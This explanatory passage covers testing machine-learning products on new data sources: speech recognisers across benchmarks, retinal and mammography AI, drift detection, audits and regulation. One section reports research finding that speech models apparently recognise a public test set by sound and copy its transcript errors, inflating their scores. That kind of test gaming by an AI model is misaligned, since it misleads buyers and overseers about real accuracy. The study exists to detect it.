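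The procedure tests three models, but the company will sell a fourth, trained on data from all three hospitals. This final model will probably do a little better at a new hospital, but nobody has measured its performance there. Testing it directly requires data from a hospital that was not used to build it. Medical researchers call this external validation.

The results should give the error rate for each source as well as the average. Errors of 5%, 7% and 12% at three hospitals average 8%, well below the rate at the third. But the worst figure among many small samples is partly due to chance. If the true error is 10% at each of 20 clinics and the company tests 100 patients per clinic, the worst clinic will typically show an error of about 16%. The company should therefore report the number of patients behind each figure and retest the worst clinic with new cases.

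### Three hospitals are three observations

Testing more scans from the same hospitals gives a more precise estimate of the model's error at each one, but it doesn't show how much the error varies between hospitals. How well the team can estimate that variation depends on how many hospitals it tests.

A buyer wants to predict the error at one further hospital. With $K$ hospitals, an average error $\bar{e}$ and a standard deviation $s$ between hospitals, the usual 95% range for the next one is

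$$\bar{e} \pm t_{K-1}\, s\,\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{K}}$$

where $t_{K-1}$ is a multiplier that grows as $K$ shrinks. For errors of 5%, 7% and 12%, $s$ is 3.6 points and the multiplier is 4.3, so the range is 8% give or take 18 points. In other words, the next hospital's error could be anywhere from zero to about 26%. Ten hospitals with the same average and spread would bring the upper end down to about 17%.

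This formula assumes that hospitals' errors follow a bell curve, which three results are too few to confirm. A cruder argument doesn't need that assumption. If the next hospital comes from the same pool as the three in the test, each of the four is equally likely to have the highest error. The next hospital therefore has a one in four chance of doing worse than all three, even if the test includes 300,000 scans from those three. With $K$ hospitals in the test, the chance is $1/(K+1)$, so getting it down to 5% takes 19 hospitals.

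Even that may be optimistic, because the hospitals that supply research data are often large teaching hospitals, and a small clinic may differ from all of them.

### How current speech systems do on new recordings

Three comparisons from 2026 tested speech recognisers on sources outside the usual benchmarks. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced WildASR, a test in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The researchers took real recordings of people reading aloud and in conversation, then changed one property at a time. They tested seven systems on the altered recordings: Whisper large-v3, GPT-4o Transcribe, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen2-Audio, Deepgram's Nova 2 and ElevenLabs' Scribe v1. The table gives average errors for two of the languages, counted in characters rather than words for Korean.

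| Condition | English, conversation | English, read | Korean, conversation | Korean, read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recording | 19.9% | 4.1% | 19.5% | 5.9% |
| Landline telephone | 20.5% | 10.4% | 24.8% | 8.8% |
| Echo | 31.9% | 9.5% | 46.6% | 15.5% |
| Distant microphone | 26.0% | 15.8% | 40.1% | 19.1% |
| Distortion from too loud a signal | 30.6% | 15.6% | 46.6% | 18.5% |
| Short gaps filled with noise | 87.6% | 6.7% | 140.5% | 12.8% |

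The last row shows the effect of inserting three or five bursts of steady noise, each 0.2 or 0.4 seconds long, between stretches of speech, where they cover no words. The bursts did little harm on read speech. On Korean conversation, the error passed 100%, so the systems must have been adding words nobody said. On Chinese conversation, the bursts raised the error only from 14.6% to 24.9%, so a company that had tested only in Chinese would have badly underestimated the error in Korean.

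Tay and colleagues point out that Gemini 3 Pro had an error of 3.8% on clean read speech and 61.2% on conversation with noise gaps. Those two conditions differ in both speaking style and noise, and conversation was much harder than reading even without added noise. Still, human listeners averaged 4.7% error on samples from WildASR, which suggests that most of the speech was recoverable, though some conditions may be harder for people than that average implies.

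The ranking of the seven models changed with the speakers. On regional accents of Chinese, Qwen2-Audio had an error rate of 7.5%, while the other six had between 37.9% and 62.5%. On accented English, Qwen2-Audio had the highest error rate of the seven, at 6.8%.

All seven speech recognition systems had trouble with English-speaking children, with error rates of at least 18.2%. Whisper's error rate was 21.7% on real children but only 3.7% on synthetic child voices speaking the same words, so a team that tested only with synthetic speech would have concluded that Whisper handled children well. Error rates were even higher for very short English utterances that drivers often say, such as "stop" and "next", ranging from 38.7% to 73.9%.

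The wording of instructions can also affect the accuracy of systems that take them. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten wordings of the same transcription request. On Chinese children's speech, its error varied between wordings with a standard deviation of 46 points. In English, the variation was at most 0.6 points.

All seven systems date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The researchers work for Boson AI, which makes its own speech models but didn't include one in the comparison.

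WildASR alters existing recordings, while *GigaSpeechBench*, from June 2026, uses new ones. *GigaSpeechBench*'s recordings are YouTube videos of spontaneous speech, transcribed by professionals, with preference given to recent uploads that models were less likely to have trained on. They cover 14 languages and regional varieties, six Chinese dialects, six English accents, twelve specialist subjects, and the speech of children and older adults. The paper tests 16 systems on the languages and also runs most of them on FLEURS, a public collection of read sentences.

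| Language | Scribe v2, read | Scribe v2, videos | Whisper, read | Whisper, videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 13.5% | 44.4% | 11.0% | 69.8% |
| Indonesian | 2.9% | 22.9% | 6.2% | 27.4% |
| Malay | 3.9% | 38.5% | 7.7% | 46.2% |
| Vietnamese | 2.7% | 10.5% | 7.9% | 18.2% |
| Japanese (characters) | 2.4% | 30.0% | 5.3% | 39.3% |
| Korean (characters) | 3.8% | 11.8% | 4.7% | 18.5% |

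Part of each increase in error occurs because the videos are harder to transcribe, not because they differ from the training data. Some dialects also have no standard spelling, so a different way of writing the same word can count as an error. Neither problem explains why the systems rank differently on the videos. On Egyptian Arabic, Meta's OmniASR had the lowest error on read sentences, 7.8%, against 19.5% for Microsoft's Azure. On the videos, Azure did better, with 47.7% against 52.4%. A buyer who chose between the two using the public test would have picked OmniASR, the less accurate system on the videos.

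Researchers at Alibaba helped build the benchmark, and Alibaba's systems had the lowest error on all six English accents and all six Chinese dialects. The systems may simply be good, but Alibaba's role in building the benchmark is a reason to want another group to repeat the comparison.

Developers of speech recognisers often publish an error rate from only one test set. In *Benchmarking Multilingual Speech Models on Pashto*, Rahman (2026) tested five recognisers fine-tuned on Pashto, each on two public sets: 512 clips from FLEURS and 13,643 from version 24 of Common Voice.

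| Starting model | Fine-tuned on | Published WER | Common Voice 24 | FLEURS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper base | Common Voice 20 | 14.0% | 35.0% | 59.0% |
| Whisper base | FLEURS | – | 71.0% | 61.0% |
| XLS-R | FLEURS | – | 70.7% | 51.9% |
| W2V-BERT | FLEURS | 14.0% | 32.5% | 35.4% |
| W2V-BERT, with added noise and changes of speed | FLEURS | – | 35.1% | 35.1% |

The first model's error more than doubled on a later release of the same collection. The fourth model's published word error rate of 14.0% is probably a mislabelled character error rate, because Rahman measured a character error rate of 13.8% on FLEURS.

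Rahman credits the added noise and speed changes with removing the loss of accuracy between Common Voice and FLEURS. The table doesn't support this very well. The same type of model without these changes did slightly better on Common Voice than on FLEURS, and better on Common Voice than the version with them. A model can have the same error on two sources even if it transfers imperfectly to one of them, because that source may be easier.

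He also ran ten models not fine-tuned for Pashto. The seven sizes of Whisper had error rates between 90% and 297% on FLEURS, and none wrote recognisable Pashto in more than 0.8% of clips. Most wrote in the script of Arabic, Dari or Urdu. A Pashto reader would notice this at once, but error rates don't show it. The best of the other models had error rates of about 40% on Common Voice and 44% on FLEURS.

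Rahman fine-tuned the five models himself, so he had no obvious motive to make them look bad. Both test sets contain only read speech, and error rates would probably be higher for conversational Pashto.

### When models learn the test

A public test can stop measuring transfer to new sources once developers have used it for long enough. The simplest cause is contamination, where test recordings end up in the training data. Suppose a fifth of the test clips were in the training set, and the model gets 2% of the words wrong on those clips and 10% on the rest. The reported error is then 8.4%, but the error on new recordings will be 10%.

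Choosing the best model by its test score has a similar effect, even when the test data stay out of training. If 50 versions of a model all have a true error of 10%, with independent measurement noise of 0.3 points, the best will typically score about 9.3%. A team that publishes only that score is partly reporting luck. If the team also uses the test to decide what to try next, the model gradually comes to fit that test's speakers, microphones and spelling.

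*Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, August 2026), a study from the voice-technology company Hume AI, looked for benchmark optimisation in 11 open speech recognisers. The method relies on mistakes in the reference transcripts of VoxPopuli, a widely used test set of European Parliament speeches. For instance, a speaker says "Thank you, Mr President", but the transcript has only "Mr President". A model that transcribes the audio accurately should include "Thank you", even though the scoring will count it as an error.

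To find mistakes in the VoxPopuli transcripts, the researchers looked for places where four speech recognisers all disagreed with the transcript in the same way. They found 1,113 such places, affecting about 3% of the words, and people who had corrected some of the clips by hand agreed with 93% of them. The six models with the lowest error rates on VoxPopuli, between 5.4% and 5.8%, reproduced 18% to 30% of the transcript mistakes. No model with an error rate of 6.5% or more reproduced more than 10%.

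If two models each mishear 4% of words and the test transcript has another 3% wrong, a model that reproduces none of the transcript's mistakes has a measured error rate of about 7%, while one that copies 30% of them has a rate of about 6.1%. This 0.9-point advantage disappears on any other audio, but it is as large as many of the differences between models near the top of a public ranking.

Copying could have an innocent explanation if the models had learned how parliamentary transcripts usually read. Several experiments count against this:

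- Copies of the test speakers' voices, made with a speech synthesiser, produced much the same copying as the real recordings. When a generic voice read the same words, many models copied less.
- The researchers collected new parliamentary speeches from June 2026, after the models' training had ended. Copies of these speakers' voices often gave results closer to the generic voice.
- Adding eight seconds of unrelated conversation to the end of a clip nearly stopped the copying in five models. Adding eight seconds of VoxPopuli did not.

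These models apparently recognise the test recordings by their sound and transcribe them differently, a shortcut like relying on the hospital's marker on an X-ray. The models could often detect the missing words, because several transcribed them correctly when given only the short stretch of sound around them. So the copying may do little harm elsewhere, but the public score still overstates how well the model will do there.

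The cause remains unclear, but speakers shared between the training and test sets do not seem to explain it. In the most widely used version of VoxPopuli, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training set, yet the models copied 22% of the mistakes for these speakers and 26% for the others. Lebryk and colleagues still advise against random splits and recommend dividing the data by date or speaker, or keeping the test set private.

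Adding noise to an old test doesn't always stop models from copying answers they saw in training. Some still did so after researchers added noise and echo to VoxPopuli. WildASR's read speech comes from the public test portion of FLEURS, so its results on that speech could be too favourable for the same reason. Videos from the past year are safer to test on until developers train on them too.

### Seven retinal screening systems

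Medical products raise the same problem, but fewer public comparisons are available. In *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) tested seven algorithms that look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The algorithms came from five companies, and one had approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. The test used 311,604 images from 23,724 US veterans screened in the Seattle or Atlanta area between 2006 and 2018. Each algorithm had to process every image, regardless of its quality.

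Sensitivity is the share of patients needing referral to a specialist whom an algorithm flags, and specificity is the share of other patients whom it clears. *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices* (Cleland, Tufail and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9% and specificity from 60.4% to 83.7%. The results were worse than the makers' own, and the least sensitive algorithm missed about half of the patients who needed a specialist.

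HealthDay (2021) reports that between 82.7% and 93.7% of the patients whom the algorithms cleared did not need referral. At the lower end, about one in six cleared patients needed referral. Some of these apparent misses may be the original graders' mistakes, so the researchers had experts regrade a subset. Most of the algorithms did no better than the human graders on that subset.

A buyer can't tell from the number of images or patients how the algorithms would perform in a third health system, because the images came from two sites in a single system serving American veterans, most of whom are men.

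A buyer also can't use the study to choose a product, because the companies asked for anonymity and the published results don't link scores to names. Ophthalmology Times' *AI algorithms a work in progress* lists the five companies and says the researchers had invited 23.

### What makers of eye products have published

Ong, Taribagil and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, searched for evidence on every product approved in Europe, Australia or the United States that analyses eye images. They found 36 products, 35 of them approved in Europe. Seven had no published study of their performance, and another eight had only one.

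The other products brought the total to 131 studies:

| Feature | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Independent of the maker | 37% |
| Stated which version of the product the researchers tested | 27% |
| Compared two or more products | 8% |
| Interventional | 8% |

Of the review's independent studies (49 in its abstract, 50 in its main text), only 11 were interventional, meaning that the product's output affected the care of real patients. One of those 11 was a randomised trial. The non-interventional studies can show how often a product agrees with a grader, but not whether patients lose less sight or wait longer for treatment.

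Researchers reported age for 52% of the 192 sets of images or patients used in the studies and ethnicity for 21%, so a clinic often can't tell whether the patients resembled its own. About 45% of the sets came from existing public or research collections. Makers can tune their products to these collections, as speech developers can to VoxPopuli.

A maker that tests its own model chooses which hospitals to include and may decide not to publish a bad result, so a buyer who sees one favourable study doesn't know how many others there were. A maker's own test can still be sound, and independence doesn't guarantee a good study.

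### The case for head-to-head trials

If each product has its own test, a buyer can't tell whether the better score belongs to a better product or to easier patients. Running every product on the same images removes that doubt. Cleland and colleagues argue that this should be normal practice before a screening service buys anything. They recommend that an independent group take these steps:

1. Define the patients, the setting and the decision the product will support.
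2. Invite every approved product that fits, and publish the list of invitations and replies.
3. Use images that no maker has trained on, with enough serious cases in each important group of patients.
4. Fix the required accuracy in advance and register it, as researchers do for drug trials.
5. Admit only companies that agree to publish their results by name.

*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial in England. Eight companies ran their systems on 1.2 million images from about 200,000 screening visits in north-east London. The systems ran on the researchers' server, without access to the human grades. Four of Cleland's co-authors took part in the trial, so their praise for its design isn't independent.

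The systems' sensitivity ranged from 83.7% to 98.7% for any retinopathy needing referral, and from 95.8% to 99.5% for the most severe form. False alarm rates varied more. Among people with no visible retinopathy, the systems flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% for review by human graders. Within single systems, the false alarm rate differed between groups of patients by 0.5 to 44 percentage points, which an overall rate would not have shown.

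The most serious practical objection is that companies can refuse to take part. Rudnicka and colleagues invited 25 companies, and eight accepted. *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, from the International Centre for Eye Health, describes a trial in Tanzania that began with 26 systems and ended with four that met its criteria and accepted open publication. A company that already has favourable data has little to gain from another test, and companies that expect to do badly will probably stay away, so the results may make the market look better than it is. A large buyer can change this by refusing to consider products that haven't taken part.

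Trials are also slow. The English companies had 15 months to submit their software, and the results, based on images from 2021 and 2022, appeared in December 2025. By then a company may be selling a different version. Cleland and colleagues want organisers to repeat the trials as new versions appear, which is easier if the images and the server remain available.

Testing can also require a very large dataset. The most severe form of retinopathy is rare, and the researchers calculated that they needed 200,000 visits to compare accuracy on it across three ethnic groups, which is more than most health services could assemble. Yet all those visits belong to one screening programme, so they count as only one observation when comparing programmes. The trial in Tanzania had only 689 patients, but a clinic in East Africa can learn something from it that it couldn't learn from more London images.

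Smaller trials can also test how well algorithms work with specific equipment. In *Comparison of 21 artificial intelligence algorithms in automated diabetic retinopathy screening*, Kubin, Huhtinen and colleagues (2024) tested 21 algorithms on one handheld camera with 156 patients. For a clinic about to buy that camera, such a study may be more useful than a large one with other equipment, although 156 patients are too few to establish how often an algorithm misses rare disease.

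### Estimating accuracy without labels

A new clinic can usually supply thousands of scans long before anyone has labelled them. Its staff can estimate a model's accuracy from these unlabelled scans in two ways, both of which also need labelled scans from the old source.

One way to estimate accuracy on the new source uses the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. If the model is well calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy. Calibration often changes with the scanner, so a common variant uses confidence only to rank the scans. The team finds the threshold $c$ at which the share of old scans with confidence above $c$ equals the model's accuracy on those scans. The share of new scans above $c$ is then the estimated accuracy on the new source.

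Suppose a model decides whether to refer a patient and is right on 900 of 1,000 labelled scans from the old machine. Its confidence is above 0.70 on 900 of the 1,000 scans, so the threshold is $c = 0.70$. On the new machine, its confidence is above 0.70 on 800 of 1,000 unlabelled scans, so its estimated accuracy there is 80%.

The other way compares two models. If both have accuracy $a$ on a yes-or-no decision and their errors are independent, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

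$$A = a^2 + (1-a)^2, \qquad a = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

The second formula assumes that the models are right more than half the time. If each is 90% accurate on scans from the old machine, they should agree on 82% of those scans. If they agree on 68% of scans from the new machine, their estimated accuracy there is again 80%.

Models trained on the same scans tend to fail on the same patients, so their errors are rarely independent. They agree more often than they would if their errors were independent, so the formula overestimates their accuracy. The team can check for this on scans from the old machine, where it knows the accuracy.

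When two models give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 32% of scans, their error rates add up to at least 32%, so at least one model is wrong on 16% or more. High agreement doesn't show that either model is accurate, because both can be wrong on the same scans.

Now suppose the new clinic follows a different referral rule. It refers patients with mild swelling, whom the old hospital only observed, and 150 of the 1,000 scans show such eyes. Under the old rule, the model was right on 120 of these and wrong on 30. Under the new rule it is wrong on the 120 and right on the 30. Its accuracy falls from 80% to

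$$\frac{800 - 120 + 30}{1{,}000} = 71\%$$

Both estimates stay at 80%. The scans are the same, so the model's confidence and its agreement with the other model are the same too. This is concept shift, and no calculation on unlabelled scans can detect it.

The estimates can also fail on a new machine if both models confidently mistake some feature of its images for disease. In the eye study, the five copies of the segmentation network disagreed about Spectralis scans, so comparing them would have given a warning. But models that have all learned to use the hospital as a clue might agree and still be wrong.

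These estimates are therefore most useful for deciding where to label first. A company with 40 new clinics could start with those where the estimate is lowest, then label a random sample from the others to check that the model performs as well there as estimated.

### What a buyer should ask to see

A maker that has tested its product properly should be able to provide most of the following:

- The error at each site, device and group of users, with the number of patients or speakers behind each figure. The number of sites matters as much as the total number of cases.
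- A list of the sources used to train and tune the product, with a statement that no patient or speaker in the test came from them. For a public test, the buyer should also ask when it came out and whether the maker used it to choose between versions.
- The exact version, threshold and instructions in the test, and confirmation that the product on sale uses the same ones.
- The number of scans or recordings left out because of poor quality, and what the product does with such cases in use.
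- The kinds of error. A recogniser's missing, invented and substituted words need separate counts, and a diagnostic needs its sensitivity and false alarm rate at the threshold the clinic will use.
- Every independent study of the product, including the unfavourable ones, and who paid for each. For a medical product, the buyer should ask whether any of them measured what happened to patients.
- A trial on the buyer's own data before the contract begins. The buyer should choose the cases, keep the labels from the maker and run the product on the equipment it already has.

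The last request often gives the most relevant answer. For the rear-view mirror, it means testing the recogniser in several car models with drivers who have never used it, and having someone transcribe what they say.

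## Setting limits and monitoring after deployment

A test result applies only to the sources in the test. De Fauw and colleagues' eye system got 5.5% of referrals wrong on Topcon scans, but a clinic with a Spectralis scanner can infer almost nothing from that about its own error rate. The maker therefore has to record which devices, software versions, sites and users the test covered, and the clinic has to prevent the system from being used outside those conditions.

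| Limit | Eye-scan system | Rear-view mirror |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Named Topcon models and scan patterns | The mirror's own microphone, at 16 kHz |
| Software | Tested versions of the scanner's software and the model | Tested versions of the audio processing and the recogniser |
| Setting | Hospitals with the same referral rules as in the test | Tested car models |
| Users | Patients like those in the test | Tested languages and accents |
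| Outside the limits | A specialist reads the scan | The driver types the destination |

Software versions belong on the list because an update can change the images even when the machine stays the same. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) studied a commercial system for breast cancer screening in the UK. After an update to the X-ray machines' software, the system marked about three times as many women for recall (an invitation back for more tests). The number of women with cancer can't have tripled at the same time, so nearly all the extra recalls must have been false alarms. The researchers had to set a separate threshold for each software version.

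Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, seem to describe the same update, though they put the increase at about fourfold. They say the update made a barely visible change to the sharpness of the images. Other kinds of scanner have the same problem. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* reports that some models for ultrasound images kept performing well after a software update and others did not.

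### A silent trial beside existing practice

In a silent trial, the system processes real cases as they arrive, but its output doesn't affect anyone's care. Staff work as usual, and their decisions are compared with the system's output. The mirror team could do this in test cars by comparing the recogniser's output with the destination the driver then typed.

In 2023, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues ran Google's mammography system silently at 12 London screening sites belonging to two services (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). They had set its threshold using images from 2016. After about two weeks, they compared its recall rate with the first human reader's and adjusted the threshold.

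| Service | System, first two weeks | Human reader | System, after adjustment | Human reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

If the system had been in use from the first day, it would have flagged about 700 more women in every 10,000 than the human readers did. The AUC was 0.98 in both the earlier tests and the silent trial, so a new threshold could fix most of the problem. If the AUC had fallen, no threshold would have restored the lost accuracy, and the team would have had to retrain the model.

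A silent trial quickly reveals extra false alarms but takes much longer to reveal missed disease. Screening found cancer in 73 of the 9,266 women in the London trial. The smaller service had only 23 such cancers, so each one missed lowered the measured sensitivity by more than four percentage points. *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers Recalled and Not Recalled* (Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues, 2024) describes a silent trial in Birmingham that lasted eight months and included 78 cancers.

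The human readers also decide who gets further tests, so a short trial can't count the cancers they miss. In Kelly and colleagues' larger study of old mammograms, the system's sensitivity was 91.3% for cancers found at the same screening. Including cancers that appeared over the next 39 months lowered it to 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader.

A trial can also reveal faults outside the model. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that a coding error in an old computer system at a Scottish screening service kept the images of 4,992 women, or 29.1%, from reaching the software. Comparing the number of scans taken each day with the number processed would reveal this kind of fault.

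### Checks on each input

Once the system is in use, a small program can check each scan before the model receives it. Medical images usually come in the DICOM format, whose file header gives the scanner's model, its software version and often its processing settings. The program compares these with the list of permitted values and sends any mismatched scan to a person.

The list can get long. Mackenzie and colleagues collected headers from 498 mammography machines in the UK, covering seven models, each with two to seven software versions in use. One model had ten different processing settings. Some Siemens machines used 80% of the standard X-ray dose and others as much as 150%. Manufacturers also store the processing settings in different parts of the header, so the program needs separate instructions for each make.

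Headers don't record every change that matters, such as a detector aging or an engineer adjusting something that has no header entry. The program should also measure the image itself, for example its average brightness, contrast and noise, and compare each figure with the range in the test scans. If it checks ten such figures, and each permitted range covers 99.9% of normal scans, up to 1% of normal scans will fail at least one check. In a clinic that takes 10,000 normal scans a year, that is up to 100 scans.

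For speech, the program can read the sampling rate from the file and then measure the energy above 4 kHz. The energy measurement catches telephone calls that an earlier component has converted from 8 kHz to 16 kHz.

Limits on a model's use leave some cases for people to handle. In the Scottish study, the software's exclusion rules kept it from reading 10.4% of the examinations it received. A clinic that plans to save staff time with such software still needs enough staff for those examinations.

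### A drift test, step by step

Drift is a change in the incoming data over time. The input checks can miss gradual drift because every scan may stay within the permitted range while the mix of scans changes. A drift test compares a group of recent scans with an older group.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several such tests, none of which needs labels for the new data. The best one overall used the model's own output. For the eye system, which gives a probability to each of four referral groups, it would work like this:

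1. Run the model on 1,000 scans from the approved machine that played no part in training, and store the four probabilities for each scan.
2. Do the same for the clinic's latest 1,000 scans.
3. Take the probabilities for "urgent". For each value $z$ from 0 to 1, find the share of old scans at or below $z$, written $F_{\text{old}}(z)$, and the share of new ones, $F_{\text{new}}(z)$. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two:

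$$Z = \max_z \left| F_{\text{old}}(z) - F_{\text{new}}(z) \right|$$

4. Convert the gap into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if nothing has changed.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other three referral groups.
6. Raise an alarm if the smallest of the four p-values is below 0.05 divided by four, or 0.0125. This division, the Bonferroni correction, keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% or less.

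Suppose 60% of the old scans have an "urgent" probability of 0.2 or less, but only 50% of the new ones do. The gap is at least 10 percentage points. With 1,000 scans in each group, any gap above about 7 points raises an alarm. With 100 in each group, the gap must exceed about 23 points, so the test would probably miss this change.

Rabanser and colleagues tested the method on datasets of small images showing digits and everyday objects. They altered the datasets by adding noise to images, rotating them or removing some of the images in one class. The table shows how often the method detected the change.

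| New images | Small changes | Medium changes | Large changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 38% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 66% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 54% | 76% | 100% |

Medical images may need larger samples. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. To simulate drift, they increased the share of male patients. Their test never raised an alarm with samples of 500 images, but with 4,000 it detected the drift once the increase reached 40%. A clinic that takes 10,000 scans a year would need almost five months to collect 4,000.

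The same study included a real change, the arrival of COVID-19 in 2020. The drift test detected it after a delay, while the model's average AUC across 14 conditions hardly changed. Results for individual conditions were more sensitive than the average, so a clinic that monitors accuracy should track each condition separately.

### What a drift alarm means

A drift alarm shows that the data have changed, but the change may be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues' test raised an alarm on the standard split of a well-known collection of handwritten digits because the sixes in the training set lean slightly further right than those in the test set. The difference had no important effect on accuracy.

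Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, compared two drift tests on two chest X-ray models. They altered the numbers inside each model in a way that mathematically could not affect its answers. A test on those internal numbers raised an alarm in all six versions of the experiment, and a test on the outputs raised none. When the researchers instead altered the images, for example by adding blur or noise, the internal test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%. Both models were already rather inaccurate on these X-rays, so the exact rates may not apply to better models.

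Testing the outputs therefore avoids some needless alarms, but it can't detect a concept shift such as a new referral rule.

The sensible response to an alarm is to label some scans. Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell new scans from old ones, then labelling the ones it most confidently classifies as new. If the deployed model does badly on these, the change is probably harmful. In their experiments, this required labelling only 0.1% to 1% of the images.

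### Why confidence can stay high

A system can also send individual cases to a person, usually when the model's confidence in its answer is low. Low confidence is often a useful warning, but high confidence on an unfamiliar scan is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, gives an early example of this problem, in which a speech recogniser trained on clean speech does very badly on noisy speech but is often highly confident in its wrong answers. Some of the authors had seen this in their own work on speech.

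There are two main reasons. The model has to divide 100% among the answers it knows, and "this scan is unlike anything I was trained on" is not usually one of them. Its confidence also comes from a score that can keep rising as the input moves further from the training data. For a choice between two answers, the usual formula is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

where $s$ is the score. Suppose a model has learned that bright patches suggest disease, and a patch of typical brightness gives a score of 2, or a probability of 88%. A new scanner with higher contrast doubles the score to 4, and the probability rises to 98%. The eye is the same, but the model is now more certain.

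A rule that sent only low-confidence cases to a person would have let through many of the errors in two studies of mammography systems. After the software update in de Vries and colleagues' study, many healthy women received scores that had suggested cancer before it. In Kelly and colleagues' study of old mammograms, the recall rate was 10.9% for a newer scanner model and 6.3% for an older one from the same manufacturer.

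Disagreement between copies of a model, such as the eye system's five segmentation networks, is a better signal in some cases. Another option is to compare the model with a person. Kelly and colleagues simulated a workflow in which the system replaces the second of two human readers, and a panel settles disagreements between the system and the remaining reader. The panel's work rose by 60%, but total reading time fell by 32%. This workflow found 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that they had found.

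This safeguard can fail when the system drifts. If false alarms suddenly double, the panel may get more cases than it can handle and may start to dismiss the system's warnings.

### How much an audit can detect

In an audit, specialists label a sample of cases and compare their answers with the system's. Of these checks, only an audit measures errors directly once the system is in use, but it can be a weak check when the disease is rare.

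Suppose a clinic takes 10,000 scans a year and 2% of them, or 200, are urgent. After it buys a new scanner, the system's sensitivity for urgent cases falls from 95% to 80%. The clinic audits a random 5% of its scans, or 500 a year.

| In one year | Old scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent cases missed | 10 | 40 |
| Urgent cases in the audit | about 10 | about 10 |
| Misses expected in the audit | 0.5 | 2 |
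| Chance of finding no misses | 60% | 13% |
| Chance of finding two or more | 9% | 60% |
| Chance of finding three or more | 1% | 32% |

The system misses 30 more urgent patients a year, but the audit can't reliably detect the increase. If the clinic treats two misses in the audit as an alarm, it has a 40% chance of overlooking the problem for a year. If it waits for three, the chance is 68%.

The clinic needs about 27 urgent cases to detect the fall in sensitivity more reliably. If it treats four or more misses among them as an alarm, it will detect the fall 82% of the time, with a 4% chance of a false alarm. A random sample would need about 1,350 scans to include 27 urgent ones. If the clinic reviews 500 sampled scans a year, that will take more than two and a half years, during which the system would miss about 80 additional patients.

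Counting the scans that the system flags wouldn't help either. If it wrongly flags 10% of the scans that aren't urgent, it flags about 1,170 scans a year with the old scanner and 1,140 with the new one. The total varies by about 32 from year to year by chance, so a drop of about 30 could easily be chance too.

A silent trial on the new scanner would work much better. The clinic takes about 190 scans a week, so it would have about 27 urgent cases in seven weeks. Its doctors would be reading every scan anyway, so most of the labels would require no extra work. No patient would depend on the system during the trial.

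The check on the scanner's model and software version must come first because it can stop the first scan from the new machine. The silent trial comes next. Drift tests and audits are still useful for unannounced changes, but they are too slow to be the main protection.

### A rule for withdrawal

The clinic should decide in advance what will make it stop using the system, because a team that has just spent a year installing it will be tempted to explain away bad results. The rule needs to name the person who can switch the system off and say who will read the scans afterwards. For the clinic in the example, it might look like this:

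| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| A scanner or software version not on the list | Block its scans at once and start a silent trial |
| Twice the usual share of flagged scans for two weeks | Return to silent running and check the threshold |
| A drift alarm | Label the most unusual recent scans within a week |
| Four or more misses among 27 urgent cases | Withdraw the system and review earlier scans |

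The exact numbers depend on how dangerous a missed case is and how many false alarms the clinic can tolerate. Kelly and colleagues found that both the human and the system's results varied widely from week to week, so a rule triggered by a single bad week would often stop a working system.

After any repair, including a new threshold or further training, the system has to pass the original test on scans from the affected source before it returns to use.

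### What regulators require

In the United States, final guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets a device maker describe future changes when it first applies for permission to sell the device. The plan should cover what will change, how the maker will develop and test each change, and what effect each could have. If FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each. A maker of eye-scan software might use a plan to add support for another scanner, with the test and the required accuracy fixed in advance.

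FDA's guidance on monitoring is still a draft. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* that FDA published the 67-page document in January 2025 to cover a device's whole life, from design to use. Under the draft, FDA expects makers to test their devices on representative groups of patients and to watch for drift after the sale, according to *AI as health care*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that FDA has made the final version a priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Even the final version will only make recommendations, so it won't be binding as a law is.

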